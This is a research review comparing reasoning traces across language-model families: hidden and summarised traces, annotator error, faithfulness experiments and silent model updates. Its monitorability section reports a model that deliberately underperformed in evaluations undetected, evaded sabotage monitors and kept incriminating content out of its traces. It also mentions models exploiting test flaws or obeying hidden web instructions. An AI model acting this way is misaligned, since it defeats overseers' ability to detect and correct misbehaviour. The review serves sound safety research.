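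Their description is therefore almost certainly wrong, though some of the Claude traces may be complete. When Anthropic launched Claude 4, it said that only about 5% of thought processes needed summarising and the rest were short enough to show in full. The summarised share was probably higher in ReasonOps, because its benchmarks include competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

This has little effect on the finding that all seven labels appear in every model, since ten other models remain, but it matters more for source identification. The classifier used label frequencies for each quarter of a trace, so it could have learned to recognise a detailed opening followed by a summary. It also confused the two Claude models with each other in 21% to 26% of cases. That could mean they reason alike, or that the same summariser wrote both sets of text. Lee and colleagues could help distinguish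 these explanations by comparing the number of tokens Anthropic billed for each response with the length of the text they received, then repeating the analysis on the traces that appear complete.

### Reasoning models with the reasoning missing

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* shows how large the effect of hidden text can be. Its ThinkARM labels cover the trace and the answer for open reasoning models, but only the answer for three closed ones, whose traces the researchers could not see.

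| Model | Text that received labels | Average tokens | Exploration | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Trace and answer | 9,250 | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| o3-mini | Answer only | 1,027 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| o1-mini | Answer only | 563 | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answer only | 2,290 | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Whole response | 2,649 | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | Whole response | 690 | 2.6% | 4.8% |

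On these figures, o3-mini looks like a model without reasoning training. It has the same share of exploration as Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned off, and a smaller share than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The annotator found about 10 tokens of exploration per response from o3-mini and 852 from DeepSeek-R1.

The ThinkARM team recognised the problem and put the closed models in a separate group. They also compared reasoning models' traces with their final answers. Moving back and forth between exploring and monitoring was among the clearest signs that a passage came from a trace, while the answers mostly progressed to the result without going back. A low figure for o3-mini is therefore expected when only its answer is visible, and is almost no evidence of how much the model explores.

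Summaries probably distort the figures less than missing traces do, but the direction of the distortion is hard to predict. A summariser might drop most checks, or it might keep a sentence for each check and shorten everything else, which would raise the checks' share. Researchers could roughly estimate the effect by summarising raw traces from an open model and labelling both versions, but they would still have to guess how a provider's summariser works.

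*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning text from four closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models, on mathematics, science and coding problems. Astra's text was the shortest and the least repetitive, judging by how little a standard compression program could shrink it. Short texts are harder to compress anyway, so these two findings may overlap. Astra's reasoning was also the most direct, with few branches or abandoned attempts. It was telegraphic and often left out elementary steps, but the types of step were broadly the same as in the other models. Luo and colleagues could not check the reasoning text against the models' own hidden traces, so the results are only suggestive.

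If the findings hold, counting checks per trace would make Astra look much less careful than the other models, while measuring checks as a share of all steps might show little difference.

### Effort, limits and sampling

Effort is the most obvious setting that changes a trace while the weights stay fixed, as Shahariar and colleagues' results for gpt-oss-20b showed. Default levels are easier to overlook, and they change between versions. Google Cloud lists a default thinking level of high for Gemini 3 Flash and medium for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference is even bigger between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, where thinking is off by default, and Claude Opus 5, where it is on. Sending the same request to both versions without specifying a setting compares the defaults as well as the models.

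Choosing the level explicitly helps, but "medium" may not produce the same amount of reasoning in two versions. A higher level may not produce a longer visible trace either, because the levels apply to the raw thoughts and not the summaries, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*.

Token limits can bias a comparison even after researchers remove incomplete traces. Lee and colleagues gave every model 65,536 tokens and discarded any trace that the limit cut short. A verbose model is most likely to reach the limit on the hardest questions, so its remaining traces come disproportionately from easier ones. Those traces may then show less hesitation than the traces of a terse model that finished every question. Researchers can avoid this by keeping only the questions that every model finished, but this excludes the hardest questions for every model.

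Sampling adds variation of its own. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one at random. The temperature setting changes how strongly the choice favours likely tokens:

```
new probability = p^(1/T), rescaled so that the total is 1

p = the token's probability at temperature 1
T = the temperature
```

Suppose a model that has just finished a calculation would write "So" with probability 80% and "Wait" with probability 20%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the chance of "Wait" falls to 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 6%. The same model would start far fewer rechecks at this point. Everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice, so a small change in temperature could have a large effect on the rest of the trace.

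### The effect of unrelated context

Text unrelated to the question can change a trace. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models the same problems under four conditions: alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, as the second question in a conversation, and together with another unrelated problem. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens for 400 olympiad-style mathematics problems, presented alone and after the Shakespeare extract.

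| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | Change in length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | −21% | 74.8% to 70.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43% | 74.5% to 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | −51% | 73.8% to 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | −14% | 82.8% to 80.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32% | 72.7% to 67.0% |

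The effect is large and varies between families, so it can reverse a comparison. Qwen's traces were 25% longer than Gemini's with the problem alone, but 17% shorter after the Shakespeare extract.

The biggest reduction was 74%, for Gemini on graduate-level science questions that came second in a conversation. Its accuracy barely fell, from 89.6% to 88.7%, so a researcher who tracked only the answers would have missed the change. The one exception to the general pattern was Kimi on mathematics problems, where its traces were 3% longer when the problem came second.

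Most of the missing text was checking. In Qwen3-32B's traces on an easier set of mathematics problems, the Shakespeare extract shortened the part before the first candidate answer by 12% and the part after it by 36%. Once the model had stated a final answer, it ended its trace 68% of the time with the extract and 57% of the time with the problem alone.

This could have happened because the models wrote different traces that needed less checking. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues took traces that were almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue the same text with different amounts of irrelevant material in the prompt. The share of continuations that ended the trace rose from 21% with no irrelevant material to 46% with 16,000 tokens of it, while the share containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%. The partial trace and the weights were identical, so the prompt must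 have caused the difference.

In Rodionov and colleagues' tests, even a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 18%. A provider that added a few paragraphs of instructions to a hidden system prompt might therefore shorten the traces and reduce the number of checks without changing the model, though the tests did not include instructions.

Reasoning models also seem more sensitive than ordinary ones to other text in the prompt. The Shakespeare extract shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 53% on the easier mathematics problems, but shortened its responses by only 19% with reasoning turned off. For Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning version wrote four times as much as the ordinary version when given the problem alone, and two and a half times as much when the extract came first. So the gap in length between reasoning and ordinary models depends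 partly on what else is in the prompt.

Conversations are particularly difficult to compare across versions. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models receive their available reasoning from earlier turns, while models released before them receive only the earlier messages. Two versions can therefore have different amounts of text in their prompts even when the visible conversation is the same. A researcher can set the newer models to ignore the earlier reasoning, or ask each question in a new conversation.

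### Language, tokens and legibility

Each model family divides text into tokens differently, so researchers who have the text should recount every trace with the same tokenizer, or count characters. For a hidden trace they have only the provider's total, so a comparison of OpenAI's and Google's totals reflects both the amount of reasoning and how each provider counts tokens.

Switching languages can also create false differences. A model that changes from English to Chinese partway through a trace, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, will often use fewer characters to say the same thing. Methods that rely on English phrases may miss the Chinese part altogether. ReasonOps, which uses a list of English openings, would probably attach a check written in Chinese to the preceding segment, so the model would appear to check less often whenever it changed language. Translating the traces first would let one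 method handle them all, but the translator's word choices would then affect the labels, much as a summariser's would.

Models also differ in how easy their traces are to read. R1's are readable by design, while Astra's telegraphic style is close to the other extreme. An annotator may recognise "Let me verify this division" but miss a check that consists of two numbers and a "yes". Splitting the text into sentences is also less reliable when the model leaves out punctuation.

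ThinkARM provides some evidence that annotators label certain kinds of text less accurately. GPT-5's labels matched the human labels for 86.0% of sentences from reasoning models and 89.3% of those from other models. The three other candidate annotators also matched the human labels less often on sentences from reasoning models, by 3.6 to 4.7 percentage points. These figures combine all the reasoning models, so they don't show whether GPT-5 labels DeepSeek's traces more accurately than Phi's.

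### How labelling errors create a difference

Unequal accuracy can make two identical models look different. Suppose that exactly 10% of the segments in each model's traces are checks. The annotator finds 85% of the first model's checks and wrongly marks 2% of its other segments as checks. The second model has a less familiar style, and the annotator finds only 70% of its checks, with 5% false alarms. The share of checks that the annotator reports is:

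```
reported share = true share × detection rate
               + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

First model:  0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.103
Second model: 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.115
```

The second model appears to check more than the first, at 11.5% of segments against 10.3%, even though the annotator misses more of its checks. There are nine times as many other segments as checks, so the annotator has more chances to label a segment as a check by mistake than to miss a real one. In 1,000 segments from each model, it misses 15 more checks from the second model than from the first, but wrongly labels 27 more segments as checks.

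Errors can also hide a real difference. If checks made up only 8.2% of the second model's segments, the annotator would report 10.3% for both models.

Collecting more traces does not remove false differences caused by annotator errors. ThinkARM has about 27,000 sentences per model. If the sentences were independent, a gap of 1.2 percentage points between two samples of that size would be more than four times its standard error, so it would be statistically significant in a routine test even if annotator errors caused it. A null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model, wouldn't detect these errors either, because both samples have the same style and the annotator makes the same errors on both.

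The most direct remedy is for people to label a random sample from each family, without knowing which model wrote what. Researchers can then estimate the annotator's detection and false-alarm rates for each family and work backwards:

```
true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate)
             / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

First model:  (0.103 − 0.02) / (0.85 − 0.02) = 0.10
Second model: (0.115 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.10
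```

This correction recovers the right answer when the rates are known exactly, but estimating them takes a lot of labelling. In a sample of 500 segments per family, only about 50 would be checks. With the rates in this example, the corrected difference between the models would then have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, much larger than the false difference the correction was meant to remove. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 7,500 labelled segments per family. ThinkARM's hand-labelled sample had roughly 470 sentences per model.

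The rates may not carry over to new material, either. An annotator that does well on algebra may do badly on code, so a sample from one subject cannot safely correct figures from another. For an update, the researchers would need labelled samples from both versions, because a change in wording could also change the annotator's accuracy. The correction also assumes that the human labels are right, but labellers often disagree, as Kim and Yang's did.

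Taking the majority label from several annotators is cheaper, but less reliable than it sounds. Suppose three annotators have the error rates in the example and make their mistakes independently. The majority label would catch 94% of the first model's checks, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 78% of the second's, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. The reported shares would be 9.5% and 8.5%, which is still a false difference of about one percentage point, but now the first model appears to check more.

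Real annotators probably don't make independent mistakes. All four of ThinkARM's candidate annotators had more difficulty labelling the output of reasoning models, which suggests that some passages confuse most annotators. A majority vote cannot fix an error that most of them share. Using several annotators is more helpful for finding problems. If they disagree about which of two model families checks its work more, researchers should not report a difference until they have labelled more traces by hand.

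None of these remedies can recover text that the provider withheld. For Claude and Gemini, even with perfect labels, a researcher could count only the checks that the summariser kept.

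## Experiments on whether a trace shows how the answer was reached

Even perfect labels describe only what a model wrote. If one family's traces contain the steps that produced the answer, while another family settles on an answer early and then keeps writing, the same number of checks would mean different things in the two. Researchers have tested for this by altering traces, planting information to see whether the model mentions it, and reading the model's internal state.

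### How the experiments work

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) is an influential early study of altering traces. If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is inserted into its trace, the altered step probably did not matter. A changed answer is harder to interpret. As Scalena and colleagues point out, the result depends on how the model reads the altered text, and the model may also reach the answer without that text.

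Many researchers, including Scalena and colleagues, therefore cut the trace after each sentence instead. They add the marker that closes the reasoning and a phrase such as "the final answer is", and the model's replies form a series of forced answers. For the longer school-play trace in the first section, the series might look like this:

| Last line the model has written | Possible forced answer |
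|---|---|
| 23 tickets at £12 is 276. | £226 |
| Wait, the children pay £7, not £12. | £181 |
| Any later line | £181 |

Here the answer stops changing after two of the eight lines, because the model can do the rest of such an easy sum without writing it down. The method would count the remaining six lines as having no effect on the answer, although they contain the whole correct calculation. Forced answering shows when a model could give its final answer, which may be well before it would stop on its own.

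In a hint experiment, the researcher adds a suggestion to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C and its trace never mentions the remark, the trace omits a cause of the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that plausible explanations can leave out such influences. The evidence is strong because the researcher knows what changed the answer, but it covers only the influence the researcher added.

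Reading the internal state means estimating from a model's activations whether its answer is already settled. This requires access to the weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models.

### How early the answer settles

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced four Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b to give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Across tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The rate of changes varied widely by task. When the models had to choose a software tool, they kept their first choice throughout in 87% to 99% of cases. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B changed its answer about 80% of the time.

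| Model | Maths: answer never changed | Maths: reasoning after last change | Multiple choice: answer never changed | Multiple choice: reasoning after last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19% | 43% | 59% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 46% | 51% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18% | 51% | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31% | 51% | 68% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 10% | 40% | 56% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 8% | 25% | 50% | 36% |

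The figures for reasoning after the last change appear to cover only questions on which the answer changed. On the other questions, the model would have given the same answer without any of the reasoning.

Neither model family consistently wrote a larger share of its reasoning after settling on its final answer. On mathematics, gpt-oss's share was smaller than any Qwen model's, but on multiple-choice questions at high effort it was larger. Raising gpt-oss's effort from medium to high increased its share on mathematics by 14 percentage points, more than the gap between any two Qwen models.

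On the mathematics problems, forced answers also often switched for up to three sentences and then switched back. When Datta and colleagues ignored these brief changes, the average number of switches fell from about 8 to about 2, and the last switch usually came earlier.

Scalena and colleagues found a much clearer difference between families. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic and science. In each trace, they looked for the "commitment boundary", the sentence that most increased the model's confidence in its answer. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace's tokens, and gpt-oss after 43% to 68%. They conclude that the boundary's position depends more on model family than on task difficulty.

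The largest increase in gpt-oss traces was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This is better evidence of a sudden commitment than the existence of a largest increase, which every trace must have. The comparison between families is less secure, because each model may have been tested on a different set of questions. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning substantially raised the model's confidence, and dropped questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning.

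If the difference is real, it matters a great deal for counting checks. If Gemma and gpt-oss each wrote a 1,000-token trace with a "wait" at token 300, Gemma would probably have settled on its answer by then, while gpt-oss would probably still be working towards one. An annotator would give both "wait" sentences the same label.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the boundary matters by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss traces by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and 95% if they came after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

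When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also deleted everything after the boundary, so the test could not show whether a later check would have caught the errors. Catching errors is the main purpose of checking, and a check that confirms a correct answer will always look useless in this kind of experiment. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text may have other functions, such as helping the model calibrate its confidence.

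### Evidence from inside the model

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, estimated when nine open models settled on an answer without making them give one. They used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had to write it at that point. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 30%. At each step, they compared this with whether the answer had yet appeared in the trace:

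```
agreement = steps where the two match / all steps

match: committed and already written, or neither
```

Average agreement across seven benchmarks was 61.9%. The researchers sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types, and 58.0% were what they call confabulated steps, where the model keeps writing reasoning while the probability of the answer barely changes. Replacing the text of steps that fell only into this type left accuracy almost unchanged.

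Unlike Scalena and colleagues, they found no significant difference between families. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.73, while Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 3 27B and a 32B R1-Distill model averaged between 0.55 and 0.57. The benchmark made a much larger difference.

Some of the variation seems to come from how faithfulness is measured. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 scored 0.895 at 7 billion parameters, 0.193 at 14 billion and 0.897 at 32 billion. It is hard to see why faithfulness would drop so sharply in the middle-sized model and then recover. All nine models scored either about 0.9 or below 0.26. One possibility is that some models copy the answer options early in the trace, so the correct answer appears long before the model has chosen it. The score also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that never reaches or writes that answer is counted as being in perfect agreement.

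Models with similar average agreement can also differ in their kinds of mismatch. The R1-Distill model and Qwen3.5-9B had nearly equal agreement, at 0.557 and 0.571, but confabulated steps made up 37% of mismatches in the first and 75% in the second. R1-Distill and Qwen2.5-32B share an architecture, so differences between them are easier to attribute to training. Confabulated steps fell from 58% of mismatches in Qwen2.5 to 37% in R1-Distill, while strong disagreements between the internal signal and the text rose from 7% to 29%. Training can therefore change how a trace relates to the answer, even within one line of models.

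Reading the traces would not have revealed this. Three annotator models that were given only the text agreed well with one another, but in 82% of the cases they examined, they chose a different type of mismatch from the one the internal measurements indicated.

It is unclear whether some families' traces are more faithful than others'. The studies whose results differ used different models, measures and questions. But none gives a reason to assume that faithfulness is equal across families, and two show that effort or training can change how much of a trace comes after the model has settled on an answer. An analyst claiming that one model checks its work more than another should force answers from both on the same questions and report separately the checks that come before and after each model settles. Outsiders cannot do this for hosted models that hide the raw trace.

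### Correct answers with invalid traces

The reasoning in a trace can also be checked for validity, regardless of what produced the trace. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial word problems in which every quantity and its dependencies are known, so a program can check whether each step uses the right inputs and does the arithmetic correctly. They trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, from scratch on valid solutions to problems of up to fifteen operations.

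On problems like those in training, right answers almost always came with valid traces, but this was less often true on longer problems. On the hardest, which needed 23 operations, the model answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of these invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantity, as if the school-play trace had multiplied the adult price by the number of children and still ended at £181.

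The researchers then trained other models on damaged traces.

| Traces used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, 23 operations | Valid traces written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 58.0% | Nearly all at first, fewer on long problems |
| 10% of the tokens in some sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 60.1% | None |
| Taken from unrelated problems | 81.7% | 17.4% | None |

Slightly scrambled traces worked as well as correct ones. Traces from unrelated problems were enough for short problems, but accuracy fell to about 20% on problems with fifteen operations, not far above the 15% that a model would score by always answering zero.

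These models have 124 million parameters and learned only one kind of problem, so the percentages are weak evidence about current reasoning models. Puduppully and colleagues stress that they measured validity, not faithfulness, since an invalid trace might accurately record invalid reasoning. But the experiment shows that two models with the same accuracy can produce traces of very different quality. The difference may only appear on problems harder than those in training, so a comparison that uses only problems like those in training could miss it.

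### Editing the traces of smaller models

If families differ in their reasoning habits, giving one model another's habits should change its answers. Chen and colleagues, who developed the LOT method for listing differences between models, tried this with Qwen3 models on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions. They first calculated how strongly each habit went with correct answers:

```
odds ratio = (correct : wrong when the habit is present)
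             / (correct : wrong when it is absent)
```

Qwen3-0.6B was more often correct when it checked that its method suited the problem, and more often wrong when it evaluated the same information repeatedly. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, checked its method more often and repeated evaluations less often.

Chen and colleagues could not rely on instructions to make the smaller models adopt the better reasoning habits. When they asked open models to begin their reasoning with a particular sentence, none did so reliably. They edited the traces instead. With its reasoning mode off, each small model summarised its own trace as a list of steps, added or removed steps according to the odds ratios, and expanded the list back into a full trace. The researchers then replaced the original trace with this one and had the model answer.

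Accuracy, averaged over ten runs, rose by between 3.3% and 5.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, 4B and 8B. The edited traces also outperformed traces the models had summarised and expanded without edits, so rewriting alone does not explain the gain.

The method failed on Qwen3-1.7B. Summarising and expanding its traces lowered its accuracy sharply, and editing the expansions recovered only part of the loss. Chen and colleagues suspect that this model is poor at following instructions.

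The experiment is good evidence that the habits LOT found are more than phrasing, because changing them affected the answers. It is weaker evidence about how the original answers arose. A model that adds a step to check its method may notice something it had never considered, so the edited trace is partly a second attempt at the question.

### Giving one model another's trace

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave models traces written by other models. They used five open models, at least three of them built on Qwen, and 100 medical calculations based on patients' notes. They had o4-mini remove any sentence that stated the answer, then inserted each trace between the receiving model's own reasoning markers.

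Different models gave the same answer 25% of the time at baseline and up to 66% of the time when they shared a trace. They converged on wrong answers as well as right ones. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Source of the trace | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | gpt-oss-20b | QwQ-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
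| Nemotron 1.5B | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| QwQ-32B | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

With OpenThinker's traces, every model scored between 21% and 26%, whatever it could do alone. Traces clearly carry influence from one family to another.

The results for gpt-oss show why this is not the same as faithfulness. The model scored 45% with no trace and 43% with its own, so its own reasoning hardly affected its accuracy, but a trace from Nemotron cut its score to 24%. A model may follow whatever reasoning appears between its markers, even on questions where it does not need any.

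A model can also follow a trace trivially, by completing its final calculation. If someone removes the answer from the terse school-play trace but leaves "231 − 50", any competent model will answer £181. Pal and colleagues removed explicit statements of the answer, but not the calculations that lead directly to it.

Their test may still be useful for comparing versions of a model. They trained two small models on the medical questions with reinforcement learning, then gave the same five models traces from before and after the training. For an R1-Distill model built on Qwen, agreement among the five rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. For a Llama model, agreement rose from 25% to 46% and accuracy from 25% to 44%. The training made both models' traces easier to follow, but only the Llama model's traces became more helpful for answering correctly.

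Traces that work well for models are not necessarily the clearest to people. Among traces from a single model, those from gpt-oss gave the highest average accuracy, but fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers rated their steps as less clear than DAPO-Qwen's.

### Useful without being faithful

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a trace can still help a monitor, an automated system that reads traces and flags suspicious behaviour, even if it is an incomplete record of the model's reasoning. Models that exploited a flaw in a test or obeyed instructions hidden in a web page have often written openly about it in their traces, in phrases such as "Let's hack". These remarks are useful if they help a monitor catch misbehaviour that it would otherwise miss.

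Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect such remarks. The first is that a model may tend to think out loud, though further training could remove this habit. The second, stronger reason is that some tasks require thinking out loud. A Transformer, the usual design for language models, processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. Korbak and colleagues infer that a model planning something difficult, such as sabotage that avoids detection, will probably have to write some of the plan down.

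The experiments partly support this. After training on irrelevant traces, Puduppully and colleagues' models solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but very few with fifteen. In Scalena and colleagues' study, traces in which gpt-oss considered several answers were more than twice as long as those in which it went straight to one, and the text before the boundary affected the outcome.

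One serious limit is that the text a model needs may not be readable, as the scrambled traces show. Korbak and colleagues accept that their argument does not guarantee that people can understand it. Another serious limit is that harmful actions may need very little reasoning. In Datta and colleagues' tool-selection task, the closest of these experiments to an agent choosing what to do, the models had nearly always decided before writing a word. What they wrote afterwards might still be useful to a monitor, but the monitor could not rely on it to show the decision being made.

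For comparisons between models, forced-answer tests are therefore no substitute for measuring monitorability directly.

### The fall in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text.

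The company tested Astra in non-adversarial and adversarial conditions. According to the system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the non-adversarial tests did not interfere with the model's signals to the monitor, while the adversarial tests gave the model a reason to evade detection. In these tests, monitorability means how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the trace contains.

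Astra's short, telegraphic traces may explain some of its lower monitorability, but probably not all of it. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability than Sol "across most output token lengths". If OpenAI compared outputs of similar length, as this suggests, Astra's traces were less informative even when they were no shorter. DiffusionGemma's traces were also shorter than Gemma's in the earlier comparison, without a loss of monitorability.

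OpenAI says Astra behaves better than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, if the flagging system relied on reading traces, Astra's less informative traces could explain some of this difference. OpenAI would need to count misbehaviour from the models' actions alone to rule that out.

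The finding is still fairly credible, because OpenAI had little to gain by reporting it and could read the raw traces of both models. Outside researchers cannot reproduce it from the summaries they receive.

### Why laboratories' figures are not comparable

OpenAI can compare Sol with Astra because it controls the tests, the monitor and access to the traces. Another laboratory's figure could differ for reasons unrelated to its model, such as easier sabotage tasks, a stronger monitor or a different way of turning the monitor's successes and mistakes into a score.

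Suppose that two laboratories each test 1,000 tasks, 20 of which involve sabotage:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage that the monitor catches | 90% (18 tasks) | 70% (14 tasks) |
| Harmless tasks that it flags | 10% (98 tasks) | 1% (about 10 tasks) |
| Average accuracy on the two kinds of task | 90% | 84.5% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 58% |

Laboratory A's model is more monitorable on one measure, and laboratory B's on the other. Neither measure shows how much the traces helped the monitor catch sabotage. A monitor that sees the model's actions might catch most of it without reading any reasoning, so each laboratory would also need to report how well its monitor does without the traces.

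In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to agree on standard evaluations of monitorability and to publish the results for each model. More than a year later, developers still had no common standard. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on one after Astra's release. He and other safety experts worried about Astra's reported use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before writing each token. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models could do most of their reasoning without writing it down.

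A shared standard would have to fix the tasks, the monitor, the scoring rule and the degree of pressure on the model to evade detection. Each laboratory would also have to run the monitor on raw traces, or let an independent evaluator do so. Until then, a drop in score between two model versions is informative if one laboratory tested both in the same way, but published scores are not a sound basis for ranking laboratories.

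## Traces and solutions compared across successive model versions

OpenAI could compare GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra because it had both models and knew which was which. Outside researchers often don't know that a model has changed.

### Why updates are hard to see

Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave an early demonstration that a model's behaviour can change greatly under the same name. They tested GPT-4 in March 2023 and again in June. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026) report that the share of its programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, with no change of version. Facchini (*Auditing a Moving Target*, 2026) adds that nobody had disclosed when or how the model was updated.

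"Ran directly" is a strict test, because a correct program fails it if the model adds a sentence of explanation before the code. The fall therefore does not show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but any software that ran its output unedited would have broken.

This can happen without any change to the weights. Chishti and colleagues cite three bugs that Anthropic reported in 2025, which affected Claude Sonnet 4 while the interface stayed the same. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another put stray characters into the output. Chishti and colleagues also tested seven Claude models by hand on 25 programming prompts. One of Sonnet 4's database functions passed every test one day and failed a test the next. They suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but the models' answers also varied between runs of the same prompt, so a single failure is weak evidence of one.

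*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and is not publicly disclosed. The change may be to the model's weights or to components around them, such as the system prompt, a safety filter or the router that decides which model answers. The paper scores nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

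| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered model names | 9 |
| Publishes release notes | 8 |
| Publishes measured safety results | 7 |
| Lists which dated version each general name points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that a response came from the model it evaluated | 0 |

DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. It documented these releases, so they were not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. But a dataset that recorded only the name could contain traces from ten different models.

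The scorecard measures disclosure, not how often silent updates happen or how much they matter. It also shows that better identification is feasible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files, so a matching hash means the files have not changed. Researchers who run open weights themselves can record such a hash with every trace.

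### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a model can change while its name stays the same. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how the model is delivered, for example with a new safety filter or default setting. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model, as Google did when it began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026.

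A longer system prompt could shorten traces while the weights stay the same, as Rodionov and colleagues' experiments with irrelevant text suggest. That change would be version drift, and it would provide little evidence about what the model had learned. Researchers cannot tell from outputs alone which kind of drift has occurred.

Facchini tested GPT-4.1 for drift by querying it under the same dated model name in September 2025 and September 2026. The model decided how much to invest in a start-up, and only the founder's name and university varied between prompts. Each round collected 5,400 responses to the same set of prompts. Facchini estimated nine effects of the founder's gender, origin and education, which differed between the two years in a joint test (p = 0.005). The extra investment for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. However, no single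 effect changed significantly once Facchini corrected for multiple tests and treated the 36 founder names as the unit of analysis.

This is fairly good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show what changed. The 2025 records also lack the model name that OpenAI returned, so only the name in the request identifies the earlier model.

Facchini repeated the experiment five weeks after the second round. GPT-4.1's elite premium was 0.38, with no detectable change. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 with identical settings, and the change remained detectable after the corrections. The first fifth of its repeated run took 48 minutes and the other four fifths took 18, so Anthropic may have served the two parts differently. A hosted system may not stay constant even for five weeks, so a short gap between two dates is not enough for a null test that compares them.

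None of this involves traces. The models replied with a single line, and Facchini turned reasoning off or set it to low where the provider allowed it.

### Changes of approach during training

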